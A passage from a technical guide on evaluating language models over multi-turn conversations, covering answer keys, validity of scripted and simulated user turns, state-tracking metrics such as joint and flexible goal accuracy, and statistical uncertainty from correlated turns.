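With some menus, these totals don't identify the error. If the prices are 2, 8 and 2, a missed reversion gives $60 \times 8 = 480$ and a missed replacement gives $40 \times 12 = 480$. If dishes 1 and 2 cost the same, a model that replaces the wrong one still gets the right total, which is why the user asks for different prices. The program should compute all four totals after the first reply and flag any conversation where two are equal.

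### Reading the prices

A simple checker for this script works as follows.

1. It looks for the three numbered dishes in the first reply, removes currency symbols and reads one price per head for each.
2. It accepts the prices only if it finds exactly three positive numbers. If the reply also gives a total, it checks that the total equals 40 times their sum, and flags the reply for a person to read if it doesn't.
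3. It computes the correct total and the three wrong ones.
4. It reads the total from the last reply and compares it with all four.

Step 4 is harder than it looks. For math problems spread over several turns, Huang and colleagues took the last bold text, or the last number if nothing was bold, and had Claude Opus 4.6 check that this was the model's actual answer. Without this check, their rule would take 720 as the answer from a plain-text reply that says the total is 480, down from 720.

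Ye and colleagues describe their checker, which scores tasks with dozens of formatting rules, as lenient in extraction and strict in scoring. For the menu, this means accepting "$4", "4.00" or "four dollars a head" as the same price, but only 480 as the total. They tested the checker on replies that deserved full marks and on copies with deliberate errors, and looked for correct replies that it marked wrong.

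The format needs to stay the same throughout the script. The evaluator can ask for numbered dishes in the first message or in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), but later messages mustn't ask for an incompatible format. *ComplexIF* (2026) bars its content messages from setting any format, because they could contradict its separate formatting rules. It also gives every model the conversation up to the final user turn and scores only the reply to that turn, so its designers had to remove 462 scoring items that concerned specific earlier replies or all of them at once. The menu checker needs the first reply for its key, so the evaluator has to save the whole transcript.

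Sometimes the checker can't read the prices. If a person can find three clear prices in the reply, the fault is in the checker, and the person can enter them by hand. If the model gave a range such as "4 to 6 dollars", or no prices, it has failed turn 1 and there is no answer key for turn 5. The evaluator should then record the final turn as unscorable and report how often this happened, rather than add the missing prices to the model's reply, which would turn it into a reference reply.

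Counting unreadable answers as wrong can lower a model's score substantially. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) built *TPBench* to test methods that shorten conversations. They asked for the user's goal and the current value of a detail in a fixed format, and gave zero to any answer their program couldn't parse. When they searched the entire answer instead, 1,269 answers from a Mistral model passed, but 273 of these had failed the stricter scoring because the program couldn't parse them. Some of the 273 may have passed the looser test by luck, but a score that drops by a fifth because of formatting is a poor measure of whether the model knew the current value.

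### Checking that an earlier turn matters

The cheapest check needs no model. The evaluator deletes or changes an earlier turn and works out the correct answer again.

| Change to the menu script | Correct final total |
|---|---|
| None | 480 |
| Start with 30 guests instead of 40 | 360 |
| Delete the replacement of dish 2 | 600 |
| Delete the question about candle wax | 480 |
| Delete the increase to 60 guests | 480 |

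The final answer depends on the original guest number and on the replacement, and the question about wax is filler. Deleting the increase to 60 guests doesn't change the correct answer, but it removes the stale number, so the model can no longer make the reversion error. To see whether this turn makes the task harder, the evaluator has to compare the model's accuracy with and without it.

Chen and colleagues made a similar check for their accepted and rejected changes. In the tasks that send commands to outside software, each of the two correct answers had to pass its own test and fail the other's. In the database tasks, they ran the original and changed queries and discarded the change if both gave the same result. For example, one task asks for cities with more than one employee under 30. The answer is Bath, and raising the age limit to 32 adds Bristol. If the result had stayed the same,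 a model could have ignored the user's decision and still been right.

Sending the final message on its own is also a useful check. Ye and colleagues write theirs so that the model can't answer from that message alone. If models do well without the history, the message probably gives away the answer or the answer is easy to guess.

Deleting a turn and rerunning the model shows whether the model uses that turn in practice. Park and colleagues tested this on 161 dialogues from MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations about services such as hotels and trains, in which the user had changed a detail. The assistant turns came from the collection, so this was a reference history. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, gave the current value of that detail in 80.1% of cases. Accuracy fell to 39.1% when the researchers deleted the user's turn containing the change. Deleting an irrelevant turn by the same speaker,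 of similar length and position, left accuracy at 80.1%, so the drop was not simply the effect of cutting a turn.

The model still got 39.1% right because other turns repeated the new value. In 108 of the 161 dialogues, the new value appeared in an assistant turn, often as a confirmation. When the researchers deleted those turns as well, accuracy fell to 1.9%. The model gave the old value in 48.4% of cases, up from 6.2% with the full dialogue, and almost never said that it didn't know.

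In a rolled-forward evaluation, the model's own replies usually contain confirmations of this kind. If the user raises the number of guests to 60, the model's reply may well begin with "I've updated the menu for 60." Deleting only the user's message leaves that number in the history, which makes the turn seem less important than it was. The evaluator should delete the message and then have the model regenerate all later replies.

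Accuracy can also stay about the same when an earlier or competing item affects the model's answers. Sun and colleagues replaced the misleading clip in their Rebind tasks with a different misleading clip. Qwen3-Omni's accuracy only fell from 52.6% to 51.7%, but the share of its answers that matched the new clip rose from 0.1% to 36.5%, so the new clip now determined many of its wrong answers. An evaluator who swaps turns should therefore save the model's answers as well as its scores.

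### Keeping filler turns neutral

Filler turns, or distractors, put distance between a fact and the question that needs it, unless they repeat the fact. In the menu script, a question about how many plates to rent would be a poor choice for turn 4, because the model would probably answer "60" and put the stale number right before the final question. If the user had asked for a nut-free menu at turn 1, a question about nut allergies at turn 4 would remind the model of the rule, so a pass at turn 5 would no longer show that it had remembered the rule from the start.

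Results from Hy-MultiTurn suggest that such reminders matter. In some of its tasks, the user mentions a fact once in passing, such as cat hair on the couch, and much later asks for flowers for the home. The correct reply leaves out lilies and other plants that are toxic to cats. When Ye and colleagues varied the assistant turns, models averaged 44.3% on these tasks with their own earlier replies, 53.4% with GPT-5.5's and 41.2% with no assistant text. By their account, strong replies turned the passing remark into an explicit requirement that later turns could use, for instance by suggesting pet-safe plants.

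Filler can also change the answer by accident. One Hy-MultiTurn task depends on the user being in seventh grade, so its designers rejected any filler that implied the user was an adult. After the run, a program can search the model's replies to the filler turns for the values being tested. If a reply repeats one, that conversation tests recall over a shorter distance than planned, and the evaluator should report it separately.

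## Keeping the user's turns valid when replies vary

Anyone who writes a script in advance has to guess what the model will have said by each turn. In the menu script, the third message asks the model to replace dish 2 with one at half its price. But a model might answer the first message by asking whether any guests are vegetarian, which is a reasonable question before a meal for 40. The second message then raises the number of guests without answering the question, and the third asks the model to replace a dish that doesn't exist. The model may invent a menu or point out that there is no dish 2, but neither reply shows whether it can keep track of a replacement.

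A scripted turn is valid in a given run if everything it refers to exists in that conversation, a sensible user could have sent it at that point, and the answer key is still right.

### How often recorded questions stop making sense

*Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest measurement of this problem. It tested four models, BERT, GraphFlow, HAM and ExCorD, on QuAC, a collection of conversations in which one person asks about a passage they can't see and another answers by quoting from it. The models could only pick out a stretch of the passage or reply that it held no answer. We can infer little about current chat models from their error rates, but a question can still lose its meaning in the same ways.

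The researchers first gave each model the recorded questions with the human answers in the history, then the same questions with the model's own answers. They also had people hold 1,446 new conversations with the models, asking 15,059 questions in total. In each conversation, the questioner asked 8 to 12 questions without seeing the passage and then checked the answers against it. Two more annotators also checked the answers, and the researchers used the majority judgment.

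| Model | F1, reference answers in the history | F1, own answers in the history | F1, own answers and rewritten questions | Accuracy with live questioners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63.2 | 54.6 | 54.5 | 82.6% |
| GraphFlow | 64.9 | 49.6 | 48.2 | 81.0% |
| HAM | 65.4 | 57.2 | 57.3 | 87.8% |
| ExCorD | 67.7 | 61.2 | 61.9 | 87.9% |

F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the recorded one, on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 scores can't be compared with the accuracy figures, because the people judging accuracy accept any correct answer, but the rankings can. GraphFlow beat BERT when the conversation contained reference answers, but BERT ranked higher when it contained the models' own answers and people judged them.

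The history is only part of the explanation. People also scored GraphFlow higher than BERT on questions that the passage could answer, at 83.2% against 75.9%. GraphFlow recognized 72.5% of the questions with no answer in the passage, while BERT recognized 95.2%. People also gave the two models different mixes of questions. The passage had no answer for 34.6% of the questions they asked BERT, against 20.6% for GraphFlow, partly because BERT so often replied that it had no answer, which left people little to follow up on.

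Li and colleagues read 100 conversations with ExCorD, the best of the four models. When the history contained ExCorD's own answers, 23% of the recorded questions became invalid, for three reasons.

| Problem | Share of invalid questions | Recorded answer | Model's answer | Next recorded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing for a word to refer to | 44.0% | The band's first song was "Punch in the Face" | No answer | "How did it fare?" |
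| Doesn't follow from the conversation | 39.1% | Billy Graham caught mumps | He recuperated in Florida | Did he retire after his mumps diagnosis? |
| Correct answer has changed | 16.9% | Steve Di Giorgio returned to the band | Greg Christian left the band | "What happened following this change in crew?" |

The last problem is the hardest to notice because the conversation still reads well. "This change in crew" could equally refer to Christian's departure or Di Giorgio's return, but the answer key covers only the return. A model that correctly describes what followed the departure would be marked wrong.

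A script can also break when the model has made no mistake. Li and colleagues traced what led to the questions in the first group. In 39.8% of cases the model had given a wrong answer, and in 9.5% it had wrongly said there was no answer. In another 37.0%, the model had answered an open question correctly, but its answer differed from the recorded one. In the other 13.6%, the recorded answer was longer and the next question referred to the extra part. About half of these broken references therefore did not come from a wrong answer. The proportion is probably higher for current models, which make fewer mistakes and have far more freedom in what they write.

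### Rewriting the broken questions

Li and colleagues tried to repair the first group automatically. They used a coreference model, a program that works out what "it" or "the festival" refers to, and ran it on each question twice, once with the human answers in the history and once with the tested model's. If the results differed, they replaced the unclear words with the name from the human version. For example, "How did it fare?" would become a question about "Punch in the Face".

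They checked this by hand on 100 conversations. Of the questions the method flagged as invalid, 72% really were (precision), and it found 72% of all the invalid questions (recall). It rewrote 68% of the correctly flagged questions properly, so it found and fixed only about half of the invalid ones ($0.72 \times 0.68 \approx 0.49$). In one failure, it changed "for doing this" to "for doing pulled" in a question about whether someone was arrested.

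Rewriting the questions barely changed the models' F1 scores, which moved by −0.1 for BERT, −1.4 for GraphFlow, +0.1 for HAM and +0.7 for ExCorD compared with the unrepaired questions. The ranking stayed the same. In passage-by-passage comparisons, rewriting matched human judgments more often than the other automatic methods did for most pairs of models, but always on fewer than 70% of passages. Replacing the broken questions with standalone versions written by people usually did worse, because these were longer and their extra details confused the models.

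These results don't show how much of the drop in F1 came from invalid questions. The repairs may have been too poor to recover the lost points, or most of the loss may have come from wrong answers in the history. Rewriting also puts part of the reference history back into the conversation, because a question that names "Punch in the Face" gives the model the answer it had just failed to find.

### Writing turns that fit more replies

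The simplest remedy is to write user turns that refer only to what the user has said. For example, "It's Wednesday now, not Tuesday" fits any email the model might have written to the tenants. But such turns are a weaker test of how a model handles its own drafts, since it can often start afresh from the user's messages, as Huang and colleagues found.

An evaluator can also choose requests that lead to predictable replies. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, tested how six models respond to a user who mentions signs of distress while asking for everyday help. The user asks for help with a message to a friend, or for something to cook with pasta and an egg. One follow-up says only that the user has none of the last ingredient, which fits almost any reply that lists ingredients. One of the researchers read 30 complete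 conversations and found only mild inconsistencies, such as a user asking for help with a trip after the model had declined to help plan it.

Peart and colleagues kept the script because it gave every model the same signs of distress. Four of the models met a standard set by mental health support workers in 26% to 59% of conversations when the user mentioned five signs in one message, but in only 3% to 6% when the user mentioned them one at a time. Because the user messages were identical, the researchers could attribute the difference to how the signs were spread out. However, a model that asks how the user is feeling, as a good model arguably should, gets a scripted reply about pasta, which cuts that conversation short.

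Other evaluators fill in part of the user's message from the model's reply. In the menu script, a program could read the name of dish 2 and send "Replace the mushroom risotto with something at half the price." This works even if the model used bullet points instead of numbers. It also makes the task slightly easier, since the model no longer has to look up which dish was second. If the program misreads the name, the mistake enters the conversation, and correcting the score afterwards won't remove it.

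*ComplexIF* planned all the user's messages first, then used a language model to adapt each one to the assistant's actual reply while keeping every requirement word for word. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for models that operate software, adds a checker and a fixer for simulated user messages. In a trial on 1,272 messages, the checker flagged 42.7%, and the fixer rewrote nearly all of those. By the checker's count, the rewritten messages had 41% fewer defects than the originals. People preferred the new version in 76 of 120 pairs, mainly where the original had ignored the context, repeated itself or failed to move the task forward.

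The evaluator can also prepare several messages and choose between them by rule. For the menu, three rules would cover most replies:

1. If the reply lists three dishes with prices, send the next scripted message.
2. If it asks about the guests' diets, answer that there are no restrictions and ask for the menu again.
3. If there is still no menu after two attempts, stop and record why.

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tests voice assistants by giving each simulated caller a decision tree of this kind. For example, a caller accepts an earlier flight if it costs less than $200 extra and otherwise declines. The conversations can vary, but there is only one correct final booking. Rules like these only cover the situations the designer thought of.

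### How TurnFlow's simulated user reacts

Real users often respond to things that no script could anticipate. In 38.7% of the recorded multi-turn sessions behind *PersonaForge* (2026), a framework for simulating users, people pointed out an error. A simulated user can also point out errors.

In TurnFlow, Chen and colleagues give the simulator a hidden specification for each of 490 scenarios. Each one states the user's circumstances, hard constraints, personality and sequence of aims, and what the tested model's final reply must and must not contain. After each reply, the simulator lists the questions the model asked, the information it still lacks and any constraints it broke. Fixed rules then determine the user's next move from this list, so two models that make the same mistake in different words should get the same kind of response.

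In one scenario, the user has to be on a live call at 4:30 but leaves the office at 4:15, and the model should notice the conflict when it plans the week. Chen and colleagues also tried a simulated user whose moves they had fixed in advance. It asked for the plan without ever mentioning the 4:15 departure, so no model could have passed. TurnFlow's simulator mentioned both times before asking for the plan. In a manual check of 40 scenarios, TurnFlow's simulator delivered the intended test in 35, compared with 14 for the user with fixed moves and 3 for one that improvised from the full specification.

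Replacing the language model inside the simulator changed the scores only a little. Chen and colleagues tested four models with three different simulators on 100 scenarios from an earlier version of the benchmark. No model's pass rate moved by more than four percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. But these are totals, so scenarios that changed from pass to fail could have been offset by others that changed from fail to pass. In the current version, the two best of nine models passed 292 and 288 of the 490 scenarios, a gap small enough that it could easily depend on the simulator.

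The researchers tested the scoring separately. A language model extracts evidence from the final reply, and ordinary code applies the pass criteria. With the replies held fixed, three extraction models led to the same verdict in 92% to 96% of cases, and each agreed with human judges on 88% to 90% of a sample of 50. This suggests that the last reply is judged reliably, but it doesn't show that the user's earlier messages were valid.

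TurnFlow also shows why an evaluator can't reuse the user messages from one simulated conversation to test every model. Chen and colleagues took scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed. When they gave the failing model the user messages from the successful conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. When they gave the passing model the messages from the failed conversation, it failed 54.2% of the time. When models received user messages saved from their own earlier conversations, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. The saved messages evidently depended partly on the model in the original conversation.

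### What a simulated user can get wrong

A simulated user can leak the answer, repair the tested model's mistakes or make mistakes of its own. Evaluators usually count critical errors, which can prevent even a perfect model from finishing the task. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test of customer-service assistants, annotators found critical errors in 12% of retail conversations and 13% of airline ones. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), from the same family of benchmarks, only 4 of 194 conversations (about 2%) had them.

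Studies that used language models as judges have found higher rates. *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), which adapts τ²-Bench to other languages, reports critical user errors in 21.0% of English conversations and up to 30.8% in the translated versions. *J-tau* (2026), a similar Japanese benchmark, reports 23.9% for one pairing with the simulator its designers later adopted. The simulators and judges differ, so these figures don't show which benchmark is better. But rates above 20% would exceed many of the gaps between models that such benchmarks report.

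Some papers give error rates per message, which look much lower. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), 4 of 312 simulated replies (1.3%) were incorrect. If errors were independent, a conversation with ten such replies would contain at least one error about 12% of the time. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen and colleagues read 2,345 simulated messages and judged that every one fitted the reply before it. But 33 of the 2,317 messages meant to carry task information failed to convey it, so a message can fit the previous reply and still make the test invalid.

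Errors that help the tested model are harder to find. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, altered a simulator in ten ways and checked whether existing quality measures detected the changes. The altered users approved broken work, gave away all their requirements at the start, helped with debugging or favored one model over the others. Three published sets of measures each detected only five or six of the ten changes, and none detected the favoritism. One set almost always rated the users who approved broken work above the unaltered ones.

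Zhou and colleagues designed a new set of measures that catches all ten, but only after seeing what the older ones missed. One of the new measures perfectly separated altered from normal groups when the altered user approved broken work in every conversation. When the user did so in only half of the conversations, no set of measures scored above an AUROC of 0.66, where 0.5 is guessing. An evaluator who wants to catch occasional undeserved approval will have to check the work that the simulated user accepted.

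Scores also vary with the choice of user simulator. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the assistant on a set of retail tasks and changed only the simulated user. The assistant's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. In AppWorld-UL, with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the main score ranged from 39.2% to 44.5% across three simulators.

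Seshadri and colleagues also compared simulated users with people. On tasks where the assistant had never succeeded with a simulated user, it succeeded with 30.8% of participants in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time, the rate with people was 39.0%. Some of this gap is probably chance, because the researchers sorted the tasks by the results of five simulated runs each, and extreme results tend to be less extreme when repeated. But an evaluator who reports a simulated success rate as an estimate for real users needs some conversations with real users to check it against.

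### Keeping a validity log

Whichever remedy the evaluator chooses, some turns will still go wrong. A log with three labels keeps them from disappearing into the score.

| Label | When to use it | Example from the menu script | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | The turn fits the conversation and the answer key holds | The model listed three numbered dishes with prices | Counts as usual |
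| Repairable | The request makes sense but its wording doesn't fit | The model labeled the dishes A, B and C, so there is no "dish 2" | Reword by a rule fixed before the run, then count it and report the number of repairs |
| Void | No rewording would restore the test, or the user gave away the answer | The simulated user says the new total must be 480 | Leave out of the pass rate and report the number |

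Each entry should record the planned message, the message sent, the label and the source of the problem (script, simulator or tested model). Repairs have to happen before the model answers. If a reviewer finds a repairable turn after the run, the evaluator should rerun the conversation from that point or mark the turn void.

The reviewer should label turns without knowing whether the model passed. Otherwise people tend to look for reasons to excuse the failures and don't examine the passes. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports an "adjusted success" rate that removes failures caused by the user or the software environment. With human users, this raised success on τ²-Bench tasks from 0.61 to 0.75. With one simulator, UserLM, it raised success from 0.22 to 0.70, so most of the apparent failures weren't the assistant's fault. But the adjustment doesn't remove passes that the assistant got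 because the user gave away the answer, so the adjusted rate is too high.

Bogavelli and colleagues avoid this by checking every conversation before they score it and rerunning the faulty ones. Across four systems, they reran 12.0% of trials because of user errors. The most common fault was that the simulated caller hung up too early, which happened in 63.9% of the trials flagged for the user's behavior. Reruns keep the number of scored conversations the same for every model, but they can inflate the score of a model whose confusing replies cause the simulator to fail, because only its smoother conversations are scored. The evaluator should therefore report the number of reruns for each model.

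If rerunning isn't possible, let $P$, $F$ and $V$ be the numbers of passed, failed and void turns. The main score is the pass rate on turns that gave a fair test, and the two extremes show how much the void turns could matter:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P}{P+F}, \qquad \text{lowest} = \frac{P}{P+F+V}, \qquad \text{highest} = \frac{P+V}{P+F+V}.$$

Suppose a model passes the final menu question in 63 of 100 conversations and fails it in 27, and the question is void in the other 10. Its score on the valid questions is 70%, but it could have been anywhere from 63% to 73% if all 100 had been valid. A second model with 68 passes, 32 failures and no void turns scores 68%, so the evaluator can't conclude that the first model is better. A fairer comparison uses only the conversations in which the final turn was valid for both models, although these may be the easier ones.

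A model shouldn't gain from making later turns void, so one that refuses to write a menu fails turn 1, just like one that leaves out the prices. If a model asks about vegetarians and the script has no answer ready, the script is incomplete and the model hasn't failed the turn. Whether the model refused or asked a question, later turns that need the missing menu are void. A later question that doesn't need the menu, such as the one about candle wax, can still count, with a note that the history contains a broken exchange.

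## Scoring turns against the current state and reporting uncertainty

In the email to the tenants, a reply that says "Tuesday" can be right at the first turn, wrong once the user moves the work to Wednesday, and right again if the user moves it back. An evaluator therefore needs a record of the state at each turn to score the replies.

### Keeping a state record

The evaluator can usually fill in the record from the script before the run.

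| Turn | User's message | Active | Replaced | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for an email saying the water will be off on Tuesday, with a phone number | Tuesday, phone number | | |
| 2 | "It's Wednesday now." | Wednesday, phone number | Tuesday | |
| 3 | "Leave out the phone number after all." | Wednesday | Tuesday | Phone number |
| 4 | "Go back to the day we had first." | Tuesday | Wednesday | Phone number |

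The "Active" column shows the current state. The last two columns list stale content, which can become active again, as Tuesday does at turn 4. If the model chooses some values itself, like the prices in the menu script, a program has to add them during the run.

*StateWise* (Varshney and Yadav, 2026) builds such a record automatically. In its scripted conversations, the user adds, changes and withdraws formatting rules, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. A program turns the list of changes into a set of active rules and a set of old ones, which are used to compute three scores. Persistence is the share of active rules that a reply obeys, and relapse is the share of old rules that it obeys. The third score is the share of conversations that succeed, meaning that every reply obeys all the active rules and none of the old ones. Over 240 conversations, the small model Llama-3.1-8B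 scored 79% on persistence and 11% on relapse, but only 28% of its conversations succeeded.

A reply can obey an old rule by accident. If the user bans the word "very" and then lifts the ban, a reply without "very" doesn't show that the model has relapsed into following the ban, because about 95% of its ordinary replies obey such a ban. Varshney and Yadav exclude a type of rule from the relapse score if more than 10% of ordinary replies satisfy it.

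Searching replies for stale words is unreliable too. *AFVE-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an approach the user has replaced still shows in later replies, notes that a reply can keep the old approach without naming it, or use a related word without going back to it. For example, an email that says "Wednesday instead of Tuesday" contains the stale day but is still correct.

The evaluator should keep the record out of the model's input. When Varshney and Yadav gave the Llama model a list of rules at every turn, with the withdrawn ones under a "do not follow" heading, the relapse rate rose from 13% to 38%. With a list of only the active rules, the rate was 15%.

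The record also needs to list which active items each reply should reflect. A correct answer to the question about candle wax contains no menu, so it doesn't show whether the model is still using the right number of guests.

### The whole state or the latest change

Researchers first worked out how to score a changing state in dialogue state tracking, a field older than today's chat assistants. A tracker reads a conversation between a customer and a booking service, and after each turn it lists everything the customer has asked for so far. The standard score is joint goal accuracy, the share of turns at which the whole list is exactly right. With $B_t$ for the true state at turn $t$, $B'_t$ for the tracker's version and $n$ for the number of turns,

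$$\text{JGA} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[B'_t = B_t].$$

Suppose each of ten turns adds one value, and the tracker's only error is a wrong value at turn 2 that it never corrects. Only turn 1 has a fully correct state, so joint goal accuracy is 10%. If the evaluator scores only the latest change at each turn, the score is 90%, because only turn 2 is wrong.

In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern in 999 test dialogues from MultiWOZ. SOM-DST, the tracker they used, ended with a wrong state in 642 of them, and the first error mostly came near the start. The zeros at later turns are therefore often poor evidence of whether the tracker understood the later requests. In 59 of the 642 dialogues, the state was temporarily correct again after the first error, which they attributed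 to coincidence or differences in annotation.

Giving credit for each correct item avoids all-or-nothing scoring but can greatly inflate scores. MultiWOZ has 30 possible items, most of which are blank in any one conversation. Slot accuracy, an older measure, gives credit for each item correctly left blank, so a tracker that predicts nothing scores about 81%. Kim and colleagues propose counting only items that appear in the true or predicted state. Their ten trackers scored 82.5% to 88.0% on that measure, compared with 96.5% to 97.6% on slot accuracy.

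Dey, Kummara and Desarkar (2022), in *Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking*, propose flexible goal accuracy, which reduces the penalty for an old error as the conversation goes on. Each turn receives a score

$$
w_t = \begin{cases}
1 & \text{if the whole state is right,}\\
0 & \text{if the tracker made a new error at turn } t,\\
1 - e^{-\lambda (t - t_{\text{err}})} & \text{if the only errors come from earlier turns,}
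\end{cases}
$$

where $t_{\text{err}}$ is the turn of the latest new error. The final score is the average of the $w_t$. With $\lambda = 0$ this is joint goal accuracy, and with a very large $\lambda$ it approaches the score for the latest change alone.

In one example from Dey and colleagues, a customer books a hotel in Cambridge over six turns. The tracker has the whole state right at the first two turns and makes new errors at the third and fifth. At the fourth and sixth, it handles the new information correctly but still carries an old error, so each of those turns earns 0.39 under flexible goal accuracy with $\lambda = 0.5$. Joint goal accuracy is 33% and flexible goal accuracy is about 46%. At the third turn, the answer key includes the hotel's area and star rating, which the customer never asked for. Dey and colleagues warn that under joint goal accuracy, such a mistake in the key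 can count against the tracker at every later turn.

The choice of score can change which system looks best. Of the four trackers that Dey and colleagues compared, TripPy had the highest joint goal accuracy, at 53.3% against 53.1% for SOM-DST. When only the latest change was scored, SOM-DST led with 82.6%, and TripPy was third with 79.7%.

Aksu and Chen (2024), in *Granular Change Accuracy*, object that these scores average over turns, even though some turns contain several changes and others none. Their measure counts each change once, as correct, wrong, missed or overshot (the tracker added something that isn't in the true state). It combines precision, the share of the tracker's changes that were right, with recall, the share of true changes the tracker caught. In one seven-turn dialogue, a tracker got only one of four values right. It still scored 48.8% on flexible goal accuracy, because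 most turns added nothing new, but 31.4% on granular change accuracy.

The table applies all four rules to the ten-turn example, with the error at turn 2 or at turn 9.

| Scoring rule | Error at turn 2 | Error at turn 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state at every turn (joint goal accuracy) | 10% | 80% |
| Latest change only | 90% | 90% |
| Flexible goal accuracy, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 75% | 84% |
| Granular change accuracy | 91% | 91% |

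Flexible and granular accuracy both detect new errors by comparing only the values that are new at a turn, so they miss the new error when a model drops an old value. This matters more for chat models than for trackers, because trackers normally carry the old state forward, while a chat model may rewrite the whole email at every turn. An evaluator who uses either measure on drafts therefore needs a separate check for regressions.

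A stricter rule gives a turn credit only if everything has been right so far. *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026) uses this rule to score whether a model sticks to an answer, so after one switch every later turn scores zero, even if the model switches back. Joint goal accuracy would give credit for switching back.

The score for the whole state at the last turn matters most to someone who will send the final email, but a developer looking for the cause of a fault needs the score for each change. Reporting both takes almost no extra work once the record exists.

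Turn-level scores are only useful if people agree on them. In *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models support people in crisis, clinicians agreed reasonably well when grading the final turn against a rubric (Fleiss' κ of 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement on labels for each turn of the same conversations was only about 0.03, so the researchers withdrew their turn-by-turn analysis.

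### Asking for a rule and testing it separately

A model that breaks a rule may have lost track of it, or it may still be able to state the rule but fail to apply it. To distinguish these cases, the evaluator can make two copies of the conversation just before the scored turn. In one copy, the user sends the next ordinary request, and in the other, the user asks the model to state the current rules. The model's answer about the rules never goes back into the main conversation.

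If the evaluator asks both questions in the same conversation, the first can change the answer to the second. In *CHARM* (2026), a role-play benchmark, GPT-4o had to decline questions that its character couldn't answer. It declined much more often when the researchers had first asked about the limits of the character's knowledge. Varshney and Yadav saw the opposite effect when they told Llama-3.1-8B to write down the current rules before each reply. Persistence fell from 79% to 59%, and the rules it listed were almost never correct.

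Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, use separate copies in their benchmark, StateTrack-Bench. The user sets one lasting rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then asks related questions without repeating it. They tested seven models at turns 3, 5, 7, 10 and 12, with 125 scored replies per model. A reply passed only if it followed the rule and did the current task. Of the 875 replies, 79 failed, and in 70 of those (88.6%) the model could still state the rule.

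The average pass rate barely changed, from 90.9% at turn 3 to 90.0% at turn 12, a difference of less than two replies out of 175. Each model had only 25 replies at each depth, so one reply changes its score by four points. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64% to 54%, three models rose by four points, two fell by four, and one stayed at 100%. Gemini accounts for 47 of the 79 failures. The other models could still state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures (84.4%).

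Zhu and Yuan don't say who wrote the assistant's turns in the shared history. Their notation for the history has no index for the model, which suggests that every model received the same text. But in one of their case studies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 keeps up a Victorian style from turn 8 to turn 15, which suggests that the history contained its own replies. The flat average is therefore weak evidence about how models handle their own earlier replies.

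The 88.6% is also less reliable than it looks. In a smaller check on 70 replies, Zhu and Yuan scored the rule and the task separately. Thirty replies failed, but 17 of them followed the rule and failed only on the task. In the other 13, the model broke the rule, and it stated the rule in only three of these cases. Gemini stated it in none of its 10 cases, although it had done so for 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. In at least one case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the rule but refused to state it, so the question partly measures willingness to answer.

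A model may break a rule it can state for reasons unrelated to the conversation. In another check on six of the models at turn 50, five replies broke a numerical rule that the model could state, and all five involved counting something within the reply. A model that can't count its own words would probably fail at turn 1 too, so the evaluator should test each rule there first.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides better evidence about self-generated histories. Seven models wrote research proposals under fixed constraints, then revised them over six turns while the user asked for more novelty and extra components. After each of the first five turns, the model had to restate the constraints in a separate copy of the conversation. Recall averaged 97.3% at the fifth check. But in some runs, a model could restate the constraints and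 still stretched or broke at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of such runs ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B.

Those rates depend heavily on the judge. With GPT-5.4 judging the same runs, they ranged from 42.1% to 98.7%, and a different model came last. Adherence fell under both judges when the user pressed for changes, so that result is more reliable than the rates. Human raters flagged 61 of 486 constraint checks as stretched or broken, while an automated judge flagged 26.

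Kruthof also found that replies cut off by the limit on output length could have been mistaken for forgetting. Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 81.2% at first because many of its restatements had hit that limit. When Kruthof raised the limit and asked again, recall was 100%.

### Why a thousand turns are not a thousand tests

The turns of a conversation share a subject, a script and all the earlier replies, so they tend to go right or wrong together. Ten turns from one conversation therefore carry less information than ten turns from ten conversations. The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how much less. It is 0 if turns in the same conversation are no more alike than turns from different ones, and 1 if every turn in a conversation gets the same result. With $m$ turns per conversation, the variance of the average score grows by a factor called the design effect,

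$$\text{DEFF} = 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

This formula comes from Kish's 1965 work on surveys, and *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) applies it to language models.

Take 100 conversations of 10 turns, with 80% of turns correct and $\rho = 0.3$. If all 1,000 turns were independent, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{1000}} \approx 1.3 \text{ points.}$$

The design effect is $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$, so the 1,000 turns carry about as much information as $1000/3.7 \approx 270$ independent ones. The standard error is $1.3 \times \sqrt{3.7} \approx 2.4$ points, and the 95% interval widens from 77.5%–82.5% to about 75%–85%.

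| Correlation within a conversation | Design effect | Effective number of turns | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 0.03 | 1.27 | 787 | 1.4 points |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 270 | 2.4 points |
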